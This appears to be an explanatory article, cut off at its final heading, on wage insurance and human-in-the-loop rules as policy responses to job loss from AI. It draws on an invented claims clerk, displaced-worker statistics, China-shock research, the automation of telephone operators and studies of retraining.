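# Wage insurance and human-in-the-loop rules as responses to job loss from AI

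## What are wage insurance and human-in-the-loop rules meant to fix?

When a worker loses a job and takes another that pays less, wage insurance temporarily covers part of the difference. A human-in-the-loop rule legally requires a person to take part in a task or decision that a machine could carry out. Both are now proposed in response to the worry that employers will use artificial intelligence (AI) for work they currently pay people to do. Neither idea began with AI. The United States paid wage insurance for about two decades to older workers who had lost jobs to foreign competition, and laws requiring that certain jobs be held by a licensed person, such as a pharmacist, are much older than that program.

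The people at issue are displaced workers. The standard American definition comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), the latest report on a survey that the government has run every two years since 1984. The definition covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or their employer abolished their position or shift. It excludes people who were fired for misconduct or resigned for a better offer. It also excludes people who were never hired in the first place, which matters a good deal for AI.

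### What a layoff costs

Ruth, an invented worker, is 52 and has processed claims at an insurance company for fourteen years. She earns $1,200 a week. The company buys a system that reads claims and drafts decisions, and it cuts forty jobs, including hers. She looks for work for twenty weeks, then takes a front-desk job at a clinic for $900 a week.

Ruth loses $24,000 in pay during the search. Unemployment insurance is a public programme meant for this kind of loss. It pays a weekly benefit, for a limited time, to people who lost a job through no fault of their own and are looking for another. In most US states it replaces part of the old wage, up to a cap, for at most 26 weeks. If Ruth's state pays her $500 a week, she recovers $10,000 of the $24,000. The benefit ends when she starts at the clinic.

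Ruth now earns $300 a week less than she did before, or $15,600 a year. In a little under eleven months, she loses more to that gap than she lost while out of work, after subtracting her benefits, and the gap may last until she retires. Unemployment insurance covers none of it. Wage insurance usually covers half, so Ruth would get $150 a week on top of her clinic wage, typically for no more than a couple of years. It would have paid her nothing if she had found no job, or one at her old wage.

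Other losses are harder to price. The insurer contributed to Ruth's health plan and pension, and the clinic may not. Her fourteen years at the insurer gave her longer holidays and some protection in earlier rounds of cuts, but at the clinic she is the newest employee and perhaps the first who would be laid off. She also knew the insurer's policies, its software and the kinds of claim that tended to go wrong, little of which is useful at a front desk. Wage insurance is usually based only on the wage, so it doesn't compensate her for any of these losses.

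Retraining programmes are meant to make up for lost skills, but it is uncertain how much retraining people need. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade (6 to 16 million, depending on how fast employers automate). By its estimate, only about one in seven could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate, so a worker in Ruth's position may have to take a course and pass an exam before her pay recovers, if it does.

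### Keeping a person in the work

A human-in-the-loop rule applies earlier, when the insurer is deciding whether to replace its clerks. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a survey of policy ideas from the Washington think tank Brookings, classes such rules as "brakes", which slow automation to gain time. It classes unemployment insurance and wage insurance as "buffers", which soften the harm once it has happened. Human-in-the-loop rules come in three forms, which protect jobs to very different degrees.

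A review rule requires a person to check or approve what a machine proposes. In 2024 California passed one that requires human judgment when an insurer uses an algorithm in decisions about health coverage, and several other states have since enacted versions of it. Under a rule like this, Ruth's employer could still let the software draft every decision if a person signs off, so it might need five reviewers instead of forty clerks.

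A reserved-task rule goes further by allowing only a person, often a licensed one, to do a named task or hold a named post. In 2025, Illinois enacted laws that prohibit using AI in place of mental health professionals and community college teachers. If the law reserved claims decisions for people, the insurer could still give its clerks better software, and might then need fewer of them, but it could not hand the decisions over to AI.

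A staffing rule requires a person, or a certain number of people, to be present. The usual example is a driver in the cab of a self-driving lorry. This kind of rule has the clearest link to employment, because each vehicle needs its own driver. As of June 2026, Brookings listed commercial lorry drivers among the workers whom pending state bills would protect from replacement, but did not list them under enacted laws.

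Concern for patients and consumers clearly motivated some of the existing human-in-the-loop laws, as Brookings notes, and a rule written to protect them can work as intended without saving any jobs. None of the three forms of these rules helps workers whose employer goes bankrupt or who have already lost their jobs.

### Why low unemployment can go with large losses

Most displaced people find work again, but often in a job that is worse than the one they lost in pay, hours, benefits, security or use of skills. Ruth's clinic job pays less, makes less use of her skills and is probably less secure.

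The official survey shows roughly how common her case is. Between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million Americans were displaced from jobs they had held for at least three years, and another 4.1 million from jobs they had held for less time. By January 2026, 66.1% of the longer-serving group had work, 18.3% were unemployed, and 15.7% were neither working nor looking for work. In that group, 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 were back at work, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64.

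The Bureau of Labor Statistics table *Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs*, which accompanies the release, shows what the new jobs paid. About 1.34 million people had gone from one full-time job to another and reported their old earnings. Of these, 27% earned at least 20% less than before, a group that would include Ruth with her cut of a quarter. Another 24% had taken a smaller cut. The remaining 49% earned as much as before or more, down from 62% in the survey two years earlier. Another 197,000 people had lost full-time jobs and now worked part time.

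These figures probably understate the loss, because they compare the new wage with the old one and leave out any raises the worker would have received by now in the old job. Economists who followed workers after import competition hit their industries found earnings gaps that lasted for years.

Very little of this shows up in the unemployment rate, the share of the labour force that has no work and is actively looking. Ruth counts as unemployed for twenty weeks, then as employed from her first day at the clinic, just as she did when she earned $1,200 a week. A former colleague who finds only fifteen hours a week also counts as employed, and one who gives up looking is no longer counted in the labour force. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported that in August 2026, when the rate was 4.1%, 4.4 million people were working part time but wanted full-time work,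 and another 5.7 million wanted a job but did not count as unemployed.

Displaced workers are also a small share of the workforce. The 18.3% of longer-serving displaced workers who were unemployed in January come to about 600,000 people in a labour force of roughly 170 million, which adds about a third of a percentage point to the unemployment rate. So the 4% rate that Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported for November 2026 is good news about how many people have work, but it is almost no help in judging how many of them took a pay cut to get it.

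### How much job loss comes from AI?

Nobody knows how many jobs AI has eliminated, but two figures dominate the discussion at the end of 2026. One comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help laid-off staff find new work. It tallies the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers had cited AI for 142,393 cuts in 2026 by the end of November, according to Newsweek (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). At the same point in 2025, the figure was 54,694.

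AI's share of all announced job cuts rose from under 5% to 21%, partly because cuts that didn't cite AI fell by half. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives a total of 692,510 announced cuts through November, 41% below the same months of 2025. The number of cuts attributed to AI is also small compared with ordinary turnover. US employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in January 2026 alone, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). At that pace, the cuts attributed to AI would make up less than 1% of the year's layoffs.

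Announced job cuts are plans, and some take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. CME Group (2026), the exchange operator, warns in its data calendar that the Challenger report does not separate cuts due soon from cuts due much later. The count is also uneven from month to month. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May, more than a quarter of the total for the eleven months.

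The larger problem is that the tally relies on the reasons employers give. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, conceded early in 2026 that AI's effect on layoffs was hard to judge and that the market seemed to reward companies for mentioning it, according to WorldatWork, an association for pay and benefits specialists. Meta laid off 8,000 people in May and gave a pivot to AI as the reason. That could mean that software now does their work, that the company wanted the money for AI investment, or that it had hired too many people and preferred a more flattering explanation. The tally would count the layoffs the same way in all three cases.

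Employers can also leave AI's role in layoffs undisclosed. Since 2025, New York has required companies to state on their layoff notices whether a mass layoff is related to AI. Giella found that no notice cited AI in the first year. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, but companies have reason to talk about AI to investors and little reason to admit to it on a government form, so the Challenger count could be too high or too low.

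The other figure is an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US. They estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept to its 2005 to 2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), an Axios article on the finding, reports that about 31.9 million such jobs exist, against some 33.4 million on the old trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs.

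RAISE US has a stake in the subject. It started with more than $500 million to spend on education and training for an automated economy, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Boak's Associated Press report, *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). That is no reason to doubt the arithmetic, but a shortfall against an extrapolated trend shows that something changed after 2019 without identifying the cause. The researchers themselves name higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, told a Senate panel in July that some of the slowdown in hiring young workers may have begun before the major generative AI models came out, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

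The same report found that in industries that use AI widely, the share of postings that were for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% lower than usual in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed across the whole economy. This evidence is more telling because it compares places with more and less AI, but those industries may also differ in other ways, such as their sensitivity to interest rates.

The evidence against a large effect is either older or no more direct than the evidence for one. In autumn 2025, Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reported, from joint work with Yale's Budget Lab, that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. AI models have improved greatly since then. More recently, Palagashvili read the early evidence as showing no broad loss of employment from AI and as fitting slower hiring better than layoffs.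 She suggested getting better evidence by linking firms' answers about their use of AI to their actual hiring and wages.

If slower hiring is the main effect so far, many of the people it hurts have not lost a job. Wage insurance needs an old wage to compare with the new one, and unemployment insurance normally requires a record of recent work. A 23-year-old whom the insurer would once have hired as Ruth's junior gets nothing from either. A human-in-the-loop rule could help that person, but only if it requires the company to keep filling the job.

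## What work did people find after losing jobs to import competition?

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Its share of the manufactured goods that Americans bought rose from 2.0% in 2000 to 7.9% in 2007 and then levelled off. American makers of furniture, clothing, toys and electronics closed or shrank. Economists call this the China shock, and they have studied it closely because it harmed some places badly and barely affected others. Enough time has also passed for researchers to follow the same workers for almost two decades, whereas the official survey of displaced workers covers only the previous three years. Some of these workers received help from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the US programme for people who lost jobs to foreign competition, but the studies below also include workers who did not.

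### Measuring the shock

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson set out the standard method in 2013. They compared commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents also work. Each zone gets an exposure score:

exposure = the sum, over all manufacturing industries, of (the industry's share of the zone's jobs) × (the rise in Chinese imports of its goods ÷ US purchases of those goods)

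Suppose that manufacturing employs 10% of the workers in each of two zones, but one zone makes only furniture and the other makes only cement. If Chinese furniture imports rise by 30% of what Americans spend on furniture, the first zone's score is 3 points. If cement imports rise by only 1% of what Americans spend on cement, the second zone's score is 0.1 points, because it faces much less new import competition.

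Imports can also rise because Americans want more furniture, which would help local factories too. To isolate the part of the increase that came from China, the economists predicted each industry's import growth from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. This method would be misleading if something else, such as a new technology, hurt the same industries in all of those countries. Tests of whether exposure was related to earlier trends mostly found no such problem.

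Manufacturing employment fell in the zones exposed to import competition, and other local employers did not hire enough people to make up for it while the shock lasted. In 2014 Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Jae Song tracked individual workers by the industry they started in. Workers from industries that competed with Chinese imports changed employers and industries more often than similar workers in other industries, but their earnings grew more slowly, and they earned less over their working lives. Researchers later found slower earnings growth among such workers in Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom too. In 2021 Autor, Dorn and Hanson extended the study of places to 2019 and found that income per person had fallen in exposed zones.

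All these estimates compare harder-hit places or workers with less affected ones, so they can't show how many jobs the country lost overall. They also leave out the lower prices that Chinese imports brought to consumers everywhere.

### The jobs came back for other people

If an area loses a machinist's job and gains a hospital porter's, a count of local jobs doesn't show whether the machinist became the porter or stopped working while a newcomer took the job. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019 by linking payroll records from 43 states to census and tax data. Their results compare a zone whose exposure to import competition was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above average with an average zone.

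By 2010, such a zone had lost 8 more manufacturing jobs than the average zone, and gained 5 more jobs of other kinds, for every 1,000 working-age people who lived there in 2000. By 2019, the manufacturing loss had grown to 14, or about one factory worker in seven, and the gain in other jobs had grown to 35. The zone had gone from 3 jobs behind the average zone in 2010 to 21 ahead in 2019.

Very few of the new jobs went to former factory workers. Of the 35, about 2 came from workers moving out of local manufacturing and 24 from people who were under 18 in 2000. Employment in the zones also grew through adults who had no job in the data in 2000, many of them immigrants starting their first American job. College graduates made up more than 95% of the net increase in employment, and women made up almost three quarters. Nearly all of the net losses fell on US-born white and Black workers without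 a college degree.

More than half of the new jobs were in health and education, in places such as doctors' offices, nursing homes and schools. Most of the others were in shops and restaurants. Autor and colleagues divided jobs into three pay bands, each with a third of all workers in 2000. The lowest band accounted for 62% of the net gain in jobs and the highest for only 6%. More than 80% of the lost manufacturing jobs had been in the middle and top bands.

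Part of that gap could reflect differences in who holds the jobs. Industry pay premiums adjust for this by measuring how much extra an industry pays for the same kind of worker. In 2000, 84% of manufacturing workers were in industries with above-average premiums, compared with 39% of other workers. All of the net job growth in exposed zones was in industries with below-average premiums. A worker without a degree who left a factory job was therefore likely to face a pay cut, even if they were as able as before.

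The recovery in jobs did not raise the share of residents who were employed, because the population grew faster than employment. In 2010 that share was 1.4 percentage points lower in the exposed zone than in the average one. In 2019 it was still about 1 point lower, though by then the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. Some of the population growth may have had little to do with trade. Exposure was associated with about 5% more growth in the working-age population by 2019, but with only about 3% more once the economists adjusted for the zones' earlier population trends or age structure. The evidence that the jobs went to newcomers seems stronger than the evidence that imports caused so many new jobs.

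More than half of the long-run fall in factory employment came from young people who never took factory jobs, a change that was harder to notice than layoffs. Researchers now suspect something similar is happening in white-collar work, where hiring has slowed more visibly than layoffs have risen.

### What happened to the factory workers

Autor and colleagues then looked only at people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000. By 2010, about 10 fewer in every 1,000 were employed among those who had started in an exposed zone than among those from an average zone. By 2019 the gap had shrunk to about 3 per 1,000. In the exposed group, 12 fewer per 1,000 still worked in local manufacturing and 16 fewer worked in another zone, but 25 more had found local work outside manufacturing.

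The drop in the number who worked elsewhere is surprising, because economists had expected people to leave places that were losing jobs. Workers may have lacked the money to move or been unwilling to leave their families. Housing also tends to become cheaper where incomes fall, and the places they could have moved to may have been losing factories too. We can't tell from the study which of these mattered most.

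Many of those who stayed found worse jobs. Workers who started in high-premium manufacturing industries were as likely as their counterparts elsewhere to be employed by 2019, but more of them were in low-premium industries because they had left manufacturing. Workers who started in the middle pay band were less likely to reach the top band and more likely to fall into the bottom one. Employment among the best-paid workers dipped in the first decade, but most of them then got back into highly paid jobs.

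Much of the harm to workers in the middle band fell on people who were still in local manufacturing, though not always with the same employer. They missed raises or promotions that similar workers got elsewhere. Those who had kept their old jobs would not count as displaced in the official survey, and wage insurance would pay them nothing.

### The cost to someone who loses a job

These averages include many factory workers who kept their jobs, so they greatly understate the loss to a person who was laid off. In 1993, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan developed the usual way to measure that loss directly, using records from Pennsylvania during the decline of its steel industry. They compared the earnings of people who had lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs with those of similar workers who had kept their jobs. This captures the missed raises that the official survey leaves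 out.

The Pennsylvania workers earned about 40% less than the comparison group when they lost their jobs and still about 25% less six years later. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) followed workers for twenty years, using national data from 1980 to 2005. Workers displaced in a typical recession lost an average of 2.5 years of previous earnings, with later losses discounted by 5% a year. Those displaced outside recessions lost less.

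*Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) uses records from Washington State, where employers must report hours as well as pay. These records make it possible to distinguish a lower hourly wage from shorter hours. The main sample has 2,690 people who had spent at least six years with one employer and lost their jobs between 2008 and 2010, when that employer cut its workforce by 30% or more. Five years after losing their jobs, these workers earned 16% less than the comparison group and had lost about one year's pay in total.

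The choice of workers in both the sample and the comparison group affects the estimated loss. Everyone in the comparison group stayed with the same employer for another seven years, which probably makes the loss look larger, since some people who escape one layoff lose or leave their jobs later. On the other hand, the study excludes displaced workers who had no earnings in the state for a whole calendar year, so it misses people who gave up work. It also includes only people who claimed unemployment benefits at some point. When Lachowska and colleagues added those who never claimed, the loss after five years rose to 23%.

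### Where the lost pay goes

In the quarter after a layoff, lost hours accounted for about three quarters of the fall in earnings. By the fifth year, displaced workers in the sample were only 2.5 percentage points less likely to have any paid hours in a given quarter, and about 70% of the remaining loss came from lower hourly pay. Their hourly wage fell by about 13% immediately after the layoff and was still down nearly 12% in the fifth year.

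Lachowska and colleagues divided that hourly loss further. Some firms pay everyone more than other firms would pay the same people, and a worker who leaves one may lose this employer premium. The economists measured the premium by following people who moved between firms. They also estimated the value of each match between worker and firm, meaning how much more a worker earned at a particular firm than the worker's usual pay and the firm's usual premium would predict. An insurance clerk who knows one company's policies and software, for example, may be worth more there than anywhere else. The rest of the loss includes lost seniority and any stigma that future employers attach to a layoff.

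Lost matches account for about 57% of the fall in hourly pay and lost employer premiums for 17%, leaving 26%. The table applies those shares to a worker like Ruth, the claims clerk who earned $1,200 a week, but uses the average Washington loss of about $190 a week instead of her own larger loss.

| Source of the loss after five years | Share of lost earnings | Dollars a week |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer paid hours | 29% | 55 |
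| Lost employer premium | 12% | 23 |
| Lost match between worker and employer | 40% | 77 |
| Other effects on hourly pay | 18% | 35 |

Moving to lower-paying firms explains surprisingly little of the pay that displaced workers in Washington lost. 70% of them moved to a firm with the same or a higher premium, yet those workers still took a substantial pay cut on average. Helping people into better-paying firms would therefore have recovered only a little of what they lost. Johannes Schmieder, von Wachter and Jörg Heining found that lost employer premiums explain almost all of the wage loss in Germany, so the same help might have recovered most of it there. Lachowska and colleagues speculate that the difference may arise because German workers' formal occupational training makes their skills easier to carry from one firm to another.

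The match estimate also needs care because it measures a gap in pay, not skill directly. A firm whose pay rules happened to favour certain workers would produce the same gap. Retraining might help someone whose skills no longer fit, but it can't restore extra pay that came from a former employer's pay rules.

### An average that few people experience

An average loss of 16% could reflect similar losses for nearly everyone, or severe losses for a few while most people recover. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) found something closer to the second among workers displaced by plant closures in West Germany between 2000 and 2005. The study compared each displaced worker with up to 20 people of the same sex, education, industry and occupation whose earnings had followed a similar path.

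The most common loss was about three months' earnings over five years, and nearly a quarter of displaced workers earned more than the workers they were compared with. A small group with very large losses pulled average earnings down. That group may look larger than it is, because the data do not cover self-employment or government jobs and the study counts people who left for them as earning nothing.

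A worker's age, sex, education and other recorded characteristics explained less than 20% of the variation in losses. Even workers with the same characteristics from the same firm fared very differently. Those who recovered tended to change firm, occupation or region quickly, while those who did badly moved less at first and then changed jobs repeatedly without regaining their old pay. Moving quickly may not have caused the recovery, since the workers employers most want also find jobs fastest. Because age and schooling explain so little of the variation in losses, a programme that uses them to decide who gets help would pay many people who need little and miss others who lose a great deal.

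Pay losses also varied widely in the latest American survey, and former factory workers did worse than average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures imply that, of the former factory workers back in full-time work, 56% earned less than before and 33% had taken a pay cut of 20% or more, compared with 27% across all industries. The share with a cut that large was about 30% for people from professional and business services, 29% for finance, and 14% for education and health. The samples are small, so the differences between industries are rough.

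Factory layoffs are also rising again. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that manufacturers displaced 642,000 longer-serving workers between 2023 and 2025, 215,000 more than in its previous survey. The survey doesn't record whether they lost their jobs to imports, machines or weak demand. Displaced managers and professionals were no more likely to be back at work than displaced production and transport workers, with 65.3% of each group reemployed.

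### Is lower-quality work a cushion?

People who lose good jobs may fall back on worse ones, so even a large shock need not cause mass unemployment. The evidence on joblessness fits this fairly well over the long run. The gap in employment between factory workers from exposed and average zones had mostly closed by 2019, and displaced workers in Washington who stayed in the labour force were nearly as likely as others to have some work after five years.

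Over the first decade, to 2010, growth in other jobs offset only about 60% of the manufacturing loss in exposed zones. When hiring picked up, employers mostly took on younger people, immigrants and graduates. Employment also fell more sharply among the lowest-paid factory workers, who had the least to fall back on, than among the best-paid. In the American survey, which does count people who have stopped looking, a third of longer-serving workers who had lost a job in the previous three years were out of work.

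People who do find work may still lose income because the new job pays less. Ruth's clinic job ends her unemployment but pays $300 a week less than her old one. If she had refused it, she might have found something better or ended up worse off. Autor and colleagues cite research in which people who stayed unemployed longer were more likely to move to a lower-grade occupation. Ruth's lower pay may result from losing the old job rather than from taking the new one, since what made her valuable to the insurer disappeared when it let her go.

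The evidence that the loss lasts for decades comes mainly from Davis and von Wachter. The Washington study followed people for only about five years after they lost their jobs. Its estimate of the loss over twenty years, also 2.5 years of earnings, assumes that the pattern continues. For someone on Ruth's old wage, that loss would be $156,000. Wage insurance at $150 a week for two years would pay $15,600, a tenth of that.

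## Are people displaced by technology worse off than those displaced by trade?

People displaced by technology are probably worse off if their whole occupation is shrinking, although no study has cleanly compared the two groups. Import competition shrinks particular industries, so a bookkeeper who loses a job at a furniture factory can still keep books for a hospital. New technology often shrinks an occupation, and can do so in every industry at once. If software takes over bookkeeping, the factory and the hospital both stop hiring bookkeepers, and the worker has to start again in another occupation, usually for less money.

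Technology tends to spread slowly. An employer that needs fewer clerks each year can wait for some to retire, whereas a factory that closes lays everyone off at about the same time. Estimates of the harm from past technologies vary widely, depending on how abruptly the work disappeared and whether a study counts everyone in the occupation or only the people who lost their jobs.

### The telephone operators

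In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next two decades AT&T, which ran most of the network, installed dial equipment in one city after another so that callers could connect themselves. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that had switched to dial with similar cities that hadn't. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city switched.

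To learn what happened to the operators themselves, the economists linked women's census records ten years apart, using online family trees to trace those who changed their names at marriage. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere, and with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years later, operators from cities that switched to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators. Most operators left within a decade anyway, so this was about a third of the women who would otherwise have stayed. Those who had been over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to have any job. The operators who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5% less than those of operators in cities without dial. This figure uses the typical pay for each occupation, so it leaves out any pay cut a woman took by starting at the bottom of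 a new one.

Very few of the women moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to private switchboards in other industries. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities gives some idea of where they went at first. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company, some of them in other cities, and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops, in offices or at private switchboards. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

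Younger women who entered the labour market after the switch were as likely to have work as those before them. More of them became typists and secretaries or served food. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when other employers had less use for these women. After the China shock, most of the new jobs also went to people who had not lost the old ones.

### When the work disappears slowly

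*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) studied a more gradual process by comparing Swedes who in 1985 worked in occupations that later shrank with people of the same age, sex, education and pay in other occupations. An occupation counted as declining if US employment in it had fallen by at least a quarter since the mid-1980s. These occupations also did much worse than others in Sweden.

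By 2013, workers who had started in the declining occupations had earned 2% to 5% less in total. Over 28 years, that comes to between 7 and 17 months of average pay. The displaced workers in Washington State lost about a year's pay in five years, but all of them had lost a job, while many of the Swedes had not. The Swedes could change occupation without a spell of unemployment, or stay until they retired. Among the Swedes, the lowest-paid third of workers in each occupation lost more, at 8% to 11% of their total earnings.

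Sweden spends heavily on retraining and helping people find work, which may have kept the losses down. But Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in the United States, using less precise data.

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) examines individual Dutch firms in years when they spent at least three times their usual share of costs on automation, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems or automated customer service. Over five years, the firms' longer-serving employees lost an average of 9% of one year's earnings. Investment in computers caused no such loss, so the harm seems to come from technology that replaces people's work rather than from new equipment in general.

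The Dutch losses came mainly from days without work. Daily pay hardly changed among those who had jobs, even though other research with the same Dutch records shows lasting wage cuts after mass layoffs. This may be because most employees stayed at the firm. If automation pushed out an extra 5 workers in 100 and each took a 12% pay cut, as the workers in Washington did, the average wage would fall by only 0.6%, which might have been too small to detect.

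In a 2020 version of the paper, Bessen and colleagues reported that unemployment benefits and other payments replaced only about 15% of the lost earnings. Five years after the investment, early retirement was 18% more common than in the comparison group and self-employment 6% more common, but each increase amounted to only about 3 people in 1,000. Employees with less than three years at the firm lost no earnings on average, perhaps because they had less knowledge tied to the old way of working, or because the firm had hired them with the new system in mind.

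### What it costs to change occupation

If other insurers still hired claims clerks, Ruth could use most of what she knows at another insurer. But if they have all bought similar software, she has to compete for front-desk jobs with people who have no claims experience, and employers have little reason to pay her more.

Huckfeldt (2021), in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, used the official survey of displaced workers from 1984 to 2018 to compare those who stayed in their occupation with those who switched. Outside recessions, full-time workers who found another job in the same occupation earned about 4% less than before. Those who changed occupation earned about 10% less, and nearly all of the extra loss fell on people who moved to a lower-paying occupation. In a second survey, which tracks people for longer, those who stayed in their occupation recovered within four years,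 while those who switched were still well behind after ten. Some of this gap may exist because employers in the old occupation rejected weaker candidates, who then had to look elsewhere.

This can happen even when the occupation survives. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used online job adverts to measure how quickly employers had added computer and software requirements to each occupation. People who lost jobs in the fastest-changing occupations suffered the largest falls in earnings, mainly because many of them left the occupation. They lacked the skills that employers now wanted, so they took lower-paid work that used the skills they had. Braxton and Taska estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. In Germany, Ivanov (2024), in *This Job Ain't What It Used to Be*, likewise found that workers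 lost more after a plant closure if the tasks in their occupation had changed more since they entered it.

Neither study is limited to layoffs caused by technology. A bookkeeper laid off from a factory because of imports may find that other firms want experience with software the factory never bought. Part of the harm that economists attribute to trade is therefore probably due to technology, which makes it hard to say which kind of displacement is worse.

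The closest thing to a direct comparison is a Goldman Sachs research note by Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, described in Fortune (2026). It uses four decades of data on more than 20,000 Americans. When people displaced by technology found new work, their pay fell by about 3% more than other displaced workers' pay did, according to the CHRO Association's *When Tech Replaces Jobs, the Fallout Can Lasts Years*. The trade outlet SightsIn Plus reported that over the next ten years, their earnings grew by 5 percentage points less than those of other displaced workers and 10 points less than those of people who had kept their jobs.

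In the note, workers count as displaced by technology if they came from shrinking occupations with a lot of routine work. Imports shrank many of those occupations too, so the group probably includes some people who lost their jobs to trade. Nearly all of the data are about earlier technologies, though several news reports presented the results as the effects of losing a job to AI.

### How AI could differ from import competition

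Import competition did most of its damage in factory towns. Insurers, banks and hospitals employ clerks almost everywhere, so AI may be less likely to ruin any one town. But a clerk who moves to another city may find employers there using the same software.

AI may also affect hiring before it causes many layoffs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the largest US payroll company and found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. There was no similar fall among experienced workers in the same occupations. When dial telephones arrived, experienced operators suffered most, while young women found other work. Young people today may also find other work, but only if other entry-level jobs still exist.

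The 13% figure may overstate AI's effect. Palagashvili noted that job postings in the most exposed occupations had peaked by spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and that payroll records miss young people who become self-employed or start a business.

The most worrying difference is that AI could automate the fallback job too. Dial equipment could connect calls, but it couldn't type letters or serve lunch, the jobs young women took instead. A language model can draft letters, answer customers and book appointments. If the clinic later automates its front desk, Ruth loses a second job, and wage insurance based on her clinic wage would start from $900 a week instead of $1,200.

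### Who could adapt?

AI can do many tasks in well-paid office jobs, and people in those jobs often have savings and skills that other employers want. Manning and Aguirre (2026) tried to measure these advantages in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* by giving each occupation a score for adaptive capacity. The score combines workers' savings, their age, how easily their skills transfer and how many jobs are nearby (Brookings, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*).

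Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median scores for ability to adapt. Another 6.1 million were highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. About 86% of this group are women, many of them in clerical and administrative jobs, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's research site. These vulnerable workers are more common in smaller cities and college towns, which have fewer other employers.

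The size of the group is uncertain. In another version of the paper, which covers 300 occupations instead of 356, Manning and Aguirre estimate it at 3.3 million. The scores are predictions about whole occupations, and nobody has yet checked them against what happened to people whom AI displaced. After the German plant closures, recorded characteristics did not predict well who lost most, so a good score for an occupation is weak reassurance for any one person in it.

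There is better evidence on whether retraining helps. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues examined 1.9 million spells of training funded by a US federal programme between 2012 and 2024. They compared trainees with similar people who had asked the programme for help but received only job search assistance. One of the economists told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the most common occupations among the AI-exposed trainees included customer service representative, cashier and office clerk.

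In the first version of their study, Hyman and colleagues found that training raised exposed workers' earnings by 25% less than other workers'. The revised version is more encouraging, with the gain for exposed workers rising from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 a quarter, or about $230 a week, in 2022 to 2024. For Ruth, an extra $230 a week would close roughly three quarters of the $300 gap between her old and new wages.

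She might gain less than that, because people who choose to train may be more determined than those who don't, and employers were unusually short of staff for part of that period. Hyman and colleagues attribute most of the gain to moves into occupations less exposed to AI. This kind of retraining depends on having enough of those jobs, and on AI not reaching them soon afterwards.

### Pay in the next job

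There is still very little direct evidence on what people earn after AI displaces them, and the longest studies of job loss end before today's models existed.

Online freelancing offers an early hint because clients can quickly change whom they hire. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied contracts on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, before and after ChatGPT's release. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, the skills and experience in a freelancer's profile became less predictive of client demand, while the hourly rate became more predictive. A displaced translator or copywriter who freelances in the same field may therefore have to compete largely on price.

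Driving and delivery work is easier to get but usually pays much less. People who move from traditional jobs into gig work typically earn 50% to 65% of their former hourly pay, according to a Goldman Sachs report covered by Quartz. If Ruth worked 40 hours a week at the insurer, she earned $30 an hour there and now earns $22.50 at the clinic. At those rates, gig work would pay her $15 to $19.50 an hour. Demand for rides and deliveries tends to drop in a downturn, when more people are likely to need the work.

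## How does wage insurance work?

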